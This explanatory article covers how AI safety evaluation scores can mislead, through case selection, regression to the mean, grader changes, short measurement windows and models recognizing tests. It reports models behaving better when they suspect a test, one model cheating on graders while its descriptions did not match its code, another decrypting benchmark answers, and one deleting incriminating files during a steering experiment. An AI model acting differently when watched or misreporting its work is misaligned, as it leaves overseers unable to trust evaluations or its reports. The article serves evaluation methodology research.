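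It is still common to build tests from questions that current models fail. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted *Humanity's Last Exam* to be difficult, so they rejected any question that leading models could already answer. Models released later have an advantage because nobody screened the questions against them. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, contains 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones. It reports results for the two sets separately, so readers can see whether GPT-3 does unusually badly on the questions chosen to be hard for it.

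A more recent check found no consistent bias. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used models from five families to filter its questions, which could have favored those families. Their scores showed no consistent advantage over three models from other families, and the differences looked more like differences in ability. But with only three outside models and large differences in ability between families, such a check could easily miss a moderate bias in either direction.

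### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The tests behind OpenAI's update on sensitive conversations belong in this group because they target its existing models' failures. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the examples as "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses". On the mental health test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 0.273 for GPT-5's August 15 release to 0.926 for the October 3 release. On the test for emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the model), it rose from 0.507 to 0.976.

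OpenAI published two other kinds of evidence alongside these scores. Without that evidence, a reader could reasonably suspect that selection had produced much of the gain.

| Evidence | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests: share of acceptable responses | August version of GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
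| Clinicians' ratings: fall in undesired responses | GPT-4o, an older model | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Production traffic: estimated fall in responses short of desired behavior | August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65%, including other new safeguards | About 80% |

For the automated tests, OpenAI ran the August model on the two new sets, which didn't exist when that model launched. Bad luck in the original selection can't account for the low starting scores, because the August model still failed 73% of the mental health cases on a fresh run, which shows a real weakness there. Since both models were tested on the same cases, changes in users or their conversations can't explain the difference.

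The rerun can't show how the two models compare on cases not picked for difficulty. Failures fell by 90% on the mental health test and 95% on the emotional reliance test, compared with 65% and about 80% in production traffic. Selecting cases the old model failed would produce larger falls on the tests, but so could other differences between the tests and traffic. On the self-harm test, where the August model already gave acceptable responses 77% of the time, failures fell by 61%, close to the figure from traffic. None of the eleven other categories in the same results table rose by more than 13 points.

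Selection could explain the whole rise in the mental health score only if the October model were no safer on such conversations overall and its weaknesses were almost unrelated to the August model's. That is very unlikely, because the October model is an update of the August one. The test is therefore good evidence that the model improved, though not a reliable measure of how much.

Psychiatrists and psychologists judged the responses, so the result doesn't depend on an automated grader, though that is a separate concern from how the test cases were chosen. Pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of responses, but random disagreement that affects both models equally makes a real difference look smaller, so it gives no reason to think the gain is inflated.

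GPT-4o is a weak baseline because it is older than the August version of GPT-5, so the 39–52% includes everything that changed between GPT-4o and the October model and can't isolate the effect of the October update. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written a response, or how it chose the conversations beyond calling them challenging. Choosing conversations where GPT-4o had failed would favor the October model, while choosing ones where the August model had failed would probably favor GPT-4o, since the October model has more in common with the August model than GPT-4o does. The three sample sizes (677, 630 and 507) add up to about the total number of responses the clinicians reviewed, so each probably covers the responses of all the models in that comparison, which leaves fewer for each model.

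Production traffic best addresses the worry about selection, because the conversations come from users rather than a file of known failures. But OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which are very rare. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To catch enough of the real cases, its detection system also flags some harmless conversations, and the company warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures substantially. The conversations before and after the update also came from different weeks. For self-harm, OpenAI attributed the 65% fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model", so it can't be credited to the model alone.

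Each of the three kinds of evidence makes up for a weakness in another, and all three show an improvement. If there were no real gain, several unrelated errors would all have to point in the same direction. OpenAI also used the more conservative figure in its headline, the 65–80% from production traffic rather than the 90% and 95% from its own tests.

### Choosing cases more fairly

The easiest remedy, which OpenAI used, is to collect fresh answers from the old model and discard the original answers that led to the cases being selected. Collecting several answers per prompt is better than collecting one, especially if users get the model at a setting that makes its answers vary.

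To remove the remaining bias, a developer can choose cases without looking at how the old model handled them. It can draw a random sample of real conversations on a topic, or ask clinicians to write cases from a list of situations that matter. Cases chosen this way usually include fewer failures, so developers understandably prefer hard cases. In the invented example, a random sample of 480 prompts would contain only about 23 failures by the old model. If a new model really failed half as often, the difference would be about two standard errors, barely enough to distinguish from chance.

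A developer can keep the hard cases if it also tests some of the easy ones and weights the results. Suppose the developer in the example keeps its 480 failed prompts and adds a random 480 from the 9,520 that passed. Each added prompt then represents about 20 that passed. On a rerun, the old model fails 19.5% of the first group and about 4.1% of the second, and the weighted average is 4.8%, its true rate. The model with unrelated weaknesses fails 4.8% of both groups, so the false 75% improvement disappears. This only requires the developer to record how many prompts it tried and how many passed, but a developer that saved only the failures can't do it.

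Researchers can also use a third model to find hard cases, so that the selection doesn't single out the old or the new model. This works only if the third model is about equally related to both. If it shares training data with the old model, it will tend to share that model's weaknesses, and the test will again favor the new model. Phang and colleagues suggested using a varied group of models as filters, which should spread the penalty among them, but this takes more computation and doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels.

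Test cases written by a model can also be biased in that model's favor. In translation tests, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) measured how much models favored themselves when they both wrote the texts and graded the results. The bias was greatest when a model's texts were very similar to one another. More varied texts reduced it significantly for Gemini and Claude but not for GPT.

Selection can also distort the "after" score. A developer that tests many candidate updates and releases the one with the best score has probably picked one whose score was partly luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in systems where a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. With 16 test questions, reused in every round, the system's final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on questions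 it had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Their correction has the same form as the regression formula. The best candidate's expected true advantage over the average candidate is its measured advantage multiplied by the fraction of the spread in scores that reflects real differences. With 16 questions, the winner's advantage on fresh questions was between 1% and 51% of the measured one. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the original and the final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Their tasks were mathematics and classifying short texts, but a safety team does much the same thing when it tunes its training against a small fixed test.

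### The correction from road safety

A road can't go back and repeat last year without its new speed camera. Road engineers therefore estimate what a fresh run would have shown, using a method called *empirical Bayes*. It combines a site's own record with the record of similar sites:

estimate = w × μ + (1 − w) × y, where w = 1 / (1 + μ/φ)

Here y is the number of crashes at the site, μ is the number expected at similar sites, and φ is larger the more alike those sites are. A larger φ gives the group more weight. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives the example of a rural road with 12 crashes in a year where similar roads would have 4. With φ = 5, the weight on the group is 5/9 and the estimate is about 7.5 crashes a year. If the authorities then improve the road and it has 6 crashes the following year, crashes have fallen by 50% from the raw count of 12 but by only 20% from the estimate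 of 7.5.

This is the regression formula again, with 1 − w in place of the correlation. The main American highway safety manual includes the method, and state transportation departments routinely use it to choose sites and evaluate improvements. In *Estimating safety by the empirical Bayes method*, Hauer, Harwood and colleagues say the correction is needed whenever a site's past record is connected with the reason for studying it.

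Correcting for regression to the mean can change a result substantially. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed an analysis of 216 urban camera sites in Britain. Adjusted for the national trend, fatal and serious collisions had fallen by 51.6% at sites with mobile cameras and 38.9% at sites with fixed ones. Adjusting for regression to the mean as well reduced these falls to 17.6% and 23.5%.

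Allsop thought the correction probably went too far. The analysts had estimated the average from ordinary main roads with the same speed limits. But engineers and police had chosen the camera sites partly for a history of speed-related collisions, so the true average for such places was probably higher. Using an average that is too low overestimates regression to the mean and underestimates the cameras' effect. Allsop quotes one analyst who said he would "gladly allow for regression" if given "an appropriate mean".

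Allsop also tried a check that needs no comparison with other roads. Sites had qualified for cameras partly on their figures for a baseline period, and six local partnerships supplied figures for the three years before it. Serious collisions or casualties rose from 757 in those earlier years to 910 in the baseline period. Had they followed the national trend, they would have fallen to about 681, so on these figures the baseline was about a third too high. Allsop warned that the six areas were not representative. An AI company with old logs could run the same simple check on its own incident counts.

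For prompts, the equivalent of similar sites would be other prompts on the same topic, and developers could argue about which prompts count as similar, as the road engineers did about sites. If the old checkpoint still runs, developers can avoid that argument by generating new answers and measuring how often it fails. Empirical Bayes is more useful for data nobody can regenerate, such as user complaints, recorded incidents or the results of a model that no longer exists. It estimates how often the old model really failed on the chosen cases but, like a rerun, doesn't reveal the new model's weaknesses elsewhere.

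### Interventions launched after a spike

Selection also occurs when people intervene because of an unusually bad period, as in Connecticut, where the governor acted after a record year of deaths. Suppose a product receives an average of 20 reports of harmful answers a week, the reports are independent, and nothing about the product or its users changes. The chance of 30 or more reports in any given week is about 2%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about two in three. A company that adds a filter after such a week can expect about 20 reports the next week, a fall of at least a third, even if the filter does nothing.

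The US Transportation Research Board's *Illustration of Regression to the Mean* makes the same point about an intersection after a bad year. Crashes there would probably fall even if it were never repaired. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes the same problem among health vendors that enroll people who had a heart attack in the previous year and count the drop in their medical costs as savings. Most of those patients would have cost less anyway, because the emergency and the surgery were over.

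The usual remedy is a longer baseline, so that the bad week or year has little effect on the average. Hess and Polak (2007), in *Effects of speed limit enforcement cameras on accident rates*, removed trend and seasonal variation from eleven years of English accident data and compared long-run averages before and after authorities installed cameras at 43 sites. Injury accidents fell by about 19% in the first year. An established method put the largest possible effect of regression to the mean at 9.69%. Hess and Polak's best estimate of the cameras' effect, from the long-run averages, was a fall of 31%. An intervention launched at the worst moment may still work, and here the simple comparison seems to have understated the benefit.

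A long baseline is misleading when the spike reflects a lasting change. If a new way around the safeguards has spread online, incidents won't return to last year's average on their own, and using that average as the counterfactual would hide a real benefit. Comparing the Camden patients' admissions with those from more than a year earlier made a program with no detectable effect seem harmful.

Researchers can also measure regression to the mean by delaying the intervention. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial of a program for patients much like Camden's, starts the program in different groups at different times, after control periods of two to eight months. The program can't have caused any fall in costs during those months. A company facing serious harm may be unable to wait that long, but it can still publish the weekly counts from before the launch so that readers can see whether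 it acted at a peak.

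## Checking whether the measurement or the model's response to being tested changed

Even when the cases are chosen fairly, a score can improve without the model improving. The developer may have changed how it measures the outcome, or the newer model may recognize the test and behave better only during it. A developer that keeps its old data can largely rule out a change in measurement as the cause. Test recognition is harder to rule out, and Anthropic has published detailed evidence on it in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

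### How the measurement changes

Anthropic's main test of its models' behavior changed a lot in nine months. In this automated audit, one AI model (the investigator) invents situations and plays the users in them, trying to draw bad behavior out of the model under test. Another model grades the transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an audit with about 400 scenario outlines and Claude Opus 4.1 as the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes one with about 1,450 outlines, a new investigator and a new grader, Claude Mythos Preview. A difference between scores in the two cards could therefore come from changes in the audit rather than in the models' behavior.

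Anthropic avoided that mistake by running older models through the new audit. It left out Claude Mythos 5, whose card had appeared three weeks earlier. The old results were not comparable because the investigator had changed since then, and Mythos 5 was not available for a rerun.

The definition of misaligned behavior can also change. The Sonnet 5 audit scores it twice, once against a written rubric and once against Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. The two scores have similar purposes, but a company that published the first for one model and the second for the next would have changed the measure as well as the model.

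The instructions a model receives during a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports how several models responded to 49 malicious requests in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Without extra safety instructions, the older Claude Haiku 3.5 refused 70.0% of the time and Haiku 4.5 refused 69.4%. With the instructions Anthropic chose before release, the rates were 79.9% and 99.2%. Comparing the older model without the instructions to the newer one with them would show failures falling from 30% to under 1%, although the models did about equally well when neither had the instructions. Anthropic gave both models the same instructions, and it reran the older models when it revised the test.

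In deployment, the measurement often comes from a classifier that flags suspect conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company adjusted the model's safeguards to produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. After such a change, the number of flagged conversations could fall even if users asked for the same things. A more sensitive classifier would raise the number and could hide a real improvement.

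### A worked example with two graders

Suppose a developer has 1,000 saved responses, and a careful panel of experts would judge 100 of them unsafe. A strict grader catches 90 of those 100 but also flags 45 of the 900 safe ones, giving a measured failure rate of 13.5%. A looser grader catches 70 and wrongly flags 9, giving 7.9%. Switching from the strict grader to the looser one lowers the measured failure rate by 41%, even though the responses are the same.

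Switching from the loose grader to the strict one can hide progress. Suppose a developer makes this switch while introducing a new model that gives only 50 unsafe responses per 1,000. The strict grader catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the 950 safe responses, so the published failure rate rises from 7.9% to about 9.3%, even though the new model gives half as many unsafe responses as the old one.

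If the developer knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of unsafe responses that the grader catches, and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. For the strict grader and the old model, (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the true unsafe rate. The correction is useful even when the grader stays the same. Without it, the strict grader would show a fall from 13.5% to 9.3%, or 31%, when the true fall is 50%, because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

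### Checks on the grading

A developer should start by keeping the old responses and regrading them with the new, strict grader. In the example, this raises their failure rate from 7.9% to 13.5%, so the change of grader added 5.6 points. When the strict grader is used for both models, the new model's failure rate is about 4.3 points lower than the old model's, and only this difference reflects the change of model.

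Regrading isn't enough when an investigator model ran the conversation, because a new investigator would have asked different things. The developer also has to rerun the old model. Outsiders often can't regrade or rerun. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some headline results depend on internal testing frameworks or on configurations the public can't use, though it found similar practices across the industry.

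The next check is blinding. Graders should receive old and new responses mixed in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. AI graders need this as much as people do. In one of Anthropic's tests, Haiku 4.5 picked the best performer from a table of anonymous models. When the same table labeled a different model as Claude, Haiku picked that model and gave a new justification, except when the performance gap was large. More recent models seem less biased. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favored transcripts labeled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale.

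A model's style is still visible when its name is hidden, so it also helps to use graders from other companies. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran a smaller audit in which it averaged the verdicts of models from three developers. Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest risk score, slightly below GPT-5's.

When a test changes repeatedly, the developer also needs *linking cases*, a fixed set of prompts and stored responses that every new grader scores again. Because the responses stay the same, any change in their score comes from the grader. With 200 linking cases, the developer in the example would be able to measure the 5.6-point shift to within about 3 points, assuming the strict grader flags everything the loose one does. The set should include plenty of borderline responses, because graders rarely disagree about obvious ones.

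Evaluators can also collect new answers to the linking prompts from each new model, but easy prompts become less useful for detecting improvement as scores approach the maximum. On Anthropic's basic test of harmful requests, Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmless responses 98.22% of the time and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, did so 99.29% of the time, which leaves little room to detect further gains.

Finally, the developer should report how often the grader is wrong, separately for safe and unsafe responses. A single agreement rate can mislead when failures are rare. The two invented graders could agree with each other on 94% of responses and still report failure rates of 13.5% and 7.9%. A grader that called every response safe would agree with the expert panel 90% of the time.

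The error rates should also be separate for each model, because a new model may mislead graders in new ways. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the independent tester peralice (2026) skimmed the runs in which a grader had marked Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The tester first took them for grading errors because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest, but then looked more closely and found that the grader was right and the descriptions did not match the code.

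### When the model recognizes the test

All of these checks can succeed and the comparison still be misleading if the newer model treats tests differently from real use. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of test cases as tests. It misbehaves at rate a when it recognizes the test and at rate b when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose both the old and the new model misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognize a test, and never when they do. If the old model recognizes 10% of the test cases and the new one recognizes 60%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 9% to 4%. That is a 56% reduction on the test, but users would see no improvement. The same can happen if the new model recognizes no more tests than the old one but changes its behavior more when it recognizes one.

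Evaluation awareness can affect tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out that it was taking a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behavior. Its output also included more frequent statements that it might be in a test. In about 13% of audit transcripts, Anthropic found the model refusing or objecting because the situation looked like a test or a trick.

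Two outside groups saw the same pattern in an early version of the model. In scenarios from the UK AI Security Institute, the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo also found less strategic deception, 0% compared with up to 12% for the comparison models. It could not rule out that awareness of being tested was part of the reason, because in at least some cases the model was more honest when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

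A model's remarks about being tested are an imperfect sign of whether it recognizes tests. When the UK institute asked the models directly to classify situations as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. It may mention testing more often without being better at recognizing it. Earlier models may also have recognized tests without saying so.

To find out whether recognizing a test affected the model's behavior, Anthropic tried to suppress that recognition inside the model. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity linked to ideas such as fiction, fakery or testing. For example, they found one pattern by subtracting the model's activity on a sentence about an AI having a conversation from its activity on a sentence about an AI undergoing testing. Then they pushed the model's activity away from each pattern while the model took a test.

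The main test used 100 *honeypots*, invented situations that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave. Normally, Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. With the patterns suppressed, it voiced suspicion less often and took misaligned actions at most 8–9% of the time, though the rate for most patterns was 0% or 1–5%. Sonnet 4's rate was about 11%. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misaligned actions, so general disruption of the model probably doesn't explain the increase.

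Anthropic stresses that the rate never exceeded Sonnet 4's. But a gap of 2 or 3 points on this test's 100 prompts could easily be chance, so the worst result does not show that Sonnet 4.5 was better than Sonnet 4. That result is probably a little exaggerated because it was the highest of 14 patterns, but suppression may have left some recognition in place.

Sonnet 4.5's advantage is clearer in the other tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised its rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crimes, where Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion only 10% of the time, it never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

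The method has weaknesses. A pattern meant to represent testing might also represent something about ethics, and altering it might damage the model's reasoning. In one run where the pattern was suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which was unusual for it.

Anthropic concluded that the model's recognition of tests explained only part of the improvement. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the company's suggestion that recognizing a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, without it intending to fool the evaluator. That would make the model less worrying, but the measured rate of bad behavior would still understate the rate in real use.

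### A withheld result and later models

Anthropic went further with Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not publish full results for one set of tests, which contained many variants of three scenarios. In these, the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often said that the scenarios were tests. Because the variants were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model recognized them as tests even when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real emergency. Anthropic did disclose that the model behaved almost perfectly, but this result offered little reassurance, although bad behavior would still have been a warning.

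That makes perfect scores on these scenarios hard to interpret. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved one. The models may behave better, or they may recognize the scenarios as tests, perhaps because they were trained on similar cases.

More recent system cards show that awareness remains common, but their figures do not form a trend.

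| Model | What Anthropic counted in its audit | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Refusals or objections based on suspicion of a test or trick | About 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Clear spoken signs of awareness | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | More than trivial spoken awareness | About 6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness linked to a specific choice | 43% |

The first three figures suggest that awareness was falling. But when Anthropic measured Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in the same way, Haiku 4.5's rate was somewhat higher. Anthropic also reported a substantial increase for Sonnet 5 over earlier models. The definition and the audit had changed between cards, so the measurement of awareness is also affected by instrument change.

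The last figure comes from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an analysis of the November 2026 card. It counts cases where a reviewer with tools for reading the model's internal activity could connect awareness to something the model did. On the same measure, the rates for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%, so this comparison does suggest an increase. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Without one, a reader can't tell how far to adjust the misbehavior scores.

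Spoken awareness of being tested may also become less informative as models gain control over their visible reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Comparisons between companies are also difficult because outsiders may not see the reasoning at all. In tests at the UK institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had access to the full reasoning of three Claude models but not of GPT-5.

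### Better behavior or better recognition

A lower misbehavior score can come from better behavior or from better recognition of tests, as in the dispute over the models newer than Mythos 5. For Sonnet 4.5, it probably came from both. The most direct way to compare the two explanations is to make the test more realistic. Misbehavior should stay low if the model really improved, but rise again if it mostly recognized tests.

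Anthropic did some of this by having another model reject questions that looked obviously artificial. This filter cut Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misaligned behavior by about 5%. If those are relative changes and the relationship is linear, removing all awareness would raise misbehavior by about 20%. It would take a 100% rise to cancel a 50% improvement. The calculation is rough, because the filter mainly removed the clumsiest cases and may have done little about tests the model recognized without saying so, but it supports the view that much of the gain was real. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that scores also improved in situations that could just as easily have come up in real use, where the model had no way to know it was being tested.

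Anthropic checked how realistic its scenarios for Sonnet 5 were using two measures of awareness, one based on internal activity and one on the model's rating of how likely a transcript was to be a test. For each measure, it calculated how often a test transcript scored higher than a real one, where 50% would mean the measure could not separate them. Both measures could separate fully invented scenarios with simulated tools from real transcripts. For scenarios built from real coding sessions, the model's ratings showed a difference but the internal measure did not. The opposite was true for invented scenarios run with real tools.

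Building tests from real sessions therefore seems to help, but the disagreement means neither measure can establish that a test is realistic. Some of the most serious situations have also never occurred, so there are no real transcripts of them to build tests from.

Another approach is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In a honeypot where models could cheat, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model therefore cheated 40% less than the older one without the sentence and 87% less with it. The improvement seems to have been real, but telling the models about the test could make it look more than twice as large.

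The experiment was small and quick, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. But an extra check supported the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively thought it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 had cheated only a third as often as Opus 5.5.

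Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it rarely covers the situations that matter most. Anthropic had another model check about 10% of the actions that early versions of Sonnet 4.5 took while staff used them for ordinary programming. Concerning behavior was rare and no more common than in earlier models. That is reassuring, and it would be surprising if the model behaved well only in tests. But Anthropic did not report a decrease, so this data does not confirm the 50% improvement in the audit. The audit consists largely of extreme situations, which seldom arise when staff write code. Confirming the improvement in real use would take far more data and longer observation, partly because serious incidents can be reported late.

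## Measuring for long enough

OpenAI published the results of its October 3, 2025 update 24 days after releasing it. A *post-intervention window* (the measurement period after an intervention) of that length can show that a change had an effect at first, but not that the effect lasted. Users may get used to the change, and attackers may find a way around it. Reports of harm may arrive after measurement ends, and the developer may replace the model.

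### How effects change after launch

The best evidence on how effects change over time comes from online platforms, which run thousands of randomized experiments a year and occasionally leave one running for months. Seasons and outside events affect both the users who got the change and those who didn't, so if the gap between the two groups narrows, the effect has probably shrunk.

A *novelty effect* is a response to a change that fades as people get used to it. In a *primacy effect*, the response grows because people need time to adjust. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) discusses both and describes experiments at Microsoft. At Pinterest, a test of badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later.

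The Pinterest case comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought novelty effects were common, but they disagreed about how often these would change a decision. They agreed that effects rarely reverse direction. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The direction of an early result is therefore usually right, even when its size is wrong. However, these experiments mostly measured visits, viewing and revenue rather than harm, and two months is still fairly short.

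The exceptions include the changes most like safety work. Participants saw more reversals when a platform changed how it judged the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality protections, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A company that judged a safety feature by how much it reduced usage in the first few weeks could drop one that users would have come to prefer.

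Some effects also take a long time to build. Participants said that a change in how a social network ranks content can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, an experiment would measure about 15% of the long-run effect after a week, 43% after 24 days and 88% after three months.

*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) suggests looking for novelty effects by calculating the effect separately for each day and checking for a steady trend. Starting an experiment on a weekend can produce a similar trend, so the paper also suggests comparing users who are seeing the change for the first time with users who have seen it often. Its example is notifications, which users respond to at first and later ignore or disable. ChatGPT's break reminders for teenagers could lose their effect in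 the same way, and a study of the first two weeks would miss the decline.

Attackers have a stronger reason to adapt than ordinary users do. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the instant model's score on one test of prompt injection through email rose from 57.5% to 99.7%. The test attacks came from the same data as the training attacks, and OpenAI cautioned that such tests overstate robustness because it can only test attacks it knows about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds tests with attackers that read the model's answers and change their strategy, including attackers not used in training. The later model, Astra, also did better than earlier models on these tests, which is better evidence that its defenses will last. In real use, though, results from the first weeks after a release mostly reflect attackers who are still using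 methods that worked on the previous model.

### Seasons and late reports

Many outcomes vary with the time of year. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Quasi-Experiments*, describe a study of 12,026 pregnant women in Detroit whose drinking rose around the winter holidays and in summer. A federal law requiring warning labels on alcohol took effect in November 1989, just before the seasonal rise. If it had taken effect in February, the usual decline after the holidays could have looked like a benefit of the labels.

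Chatbot use probably varies by season too, if only because of school terms. OpenAI compared an August version of its model with an October one, so the production traffic it used came partly from different points in the school year. Separating a seasonal pattern from an intervention's effect usually takes at least two years of data, but few versions of ChatGPT's default model last more than a few months.

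Late reports can also make incidents seem to fall when they haven't. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and the company hears of 60 by the end of the same month, 20 during the next month and the rest later. At the end of March, it will know of 80 incidents from February and 60 from March. Incidents will seem to have fallen by 25%, although the actual number hasn't changed. To avoid this, the company can count only reports that arrive within a fixed time of each incident, such as 30 days, or wait until nearly all the reports have arrived.

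Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found a mean delay of 170 days between incidents involving autonomous vehicles and media reports of them. The curve they fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so most reports came fairly quickly and a minority came very late. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day. The number of vehicle incidents trended upward when the researchers counted by the date of the incident, but downward when they counted by the date of the report.

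### What followed OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI kept testing later models for the problems that the October update addressed, so readers can follow the scores for several months. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) appeared 40 days after the update. The cards for the next three instant models followed at intervals of one to three months.

The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses, first for mental health and then for emotional reliance. Each column represents a system card. Scores from March 2026 onward come from a new test.

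| Model | Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 | Dec 2025 | Mar 2026 | May 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 27.3 / 50.7 | 25.1 / 68.8 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5, October version | 92.6 / 97.6 | 94.4 / 98.6 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 88.3 / 94.5 | 88.3 / 94.5 | 83.2 / 94.5 | 81.8 / 97.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | – | 99.5 / 93.8 | 100 / 95.2 | 100 / 99.2 | – |
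| GPT-5.3 Instant | – | – | – | 98.5 / 99.2 | 100 / 99.5 | 98.4 / 98.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | – | – | 99.9 / 96.3 | 99.6 / 96.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | – | – | – | 99.1 / 98.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – | – | 98.1 / 96.1 |

In November, GPT-5.1 Instant scored about 6 points lower than the October version on mental health and 4 points lower on emotional reliance. OpenAI called both declines slight, though the rate of unacceptable responses roughly doubled on mental health (from 5.6% to 11.7%) and quadrupled on emotional reliance (from 1.4% to 5.5%). The August version had failed 75% and 31% of the time, so GPT-5.1 lost only about 9% of the August-to-October improvement on mental health and 14% on emotional reliance. The card gives no sample sizes or intervals for these scores, and early measurements from real traffic, which had wide error bars, did not clearly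 confirm either decline.

GPT-5.2 Instant scored higher on mental health than the October version. Its emotional reliance score fell slightly further but stayed far above the August score. The December card doesn't list the October version, but it gives the same two scores for GPT-5.1 as the November card, which suggests that the test didn't change between the two cards.

The original series stops there. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model says. The old tests graded only the final response in a fixed conversation, and the models had come close to the maximum score. The new tests grade every message the model writes, so their percentages are hard to compare with the old ones. If a conversation had ten replies and failures were independent, a score of 96% would mean that about a third of conversations contained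 at least one failure.

OpenAI reran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new tests, so the March card has its own baseline. OpenAI did not include the October version in the rerun, so readers cannot use these cards to compare that version directly with anything released after December.

The rows of the table show how much a score can change while the model's name stays the same. The August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in one card and, 16 days later, 68.8% in another. Between the March card and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1's failures on emotional reliance fell by more than half. OpenAI attributes such differences to later versions of the models and to variation in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that scores from earlier cards should generally not be compared directly, because policies, graders and datasets change.

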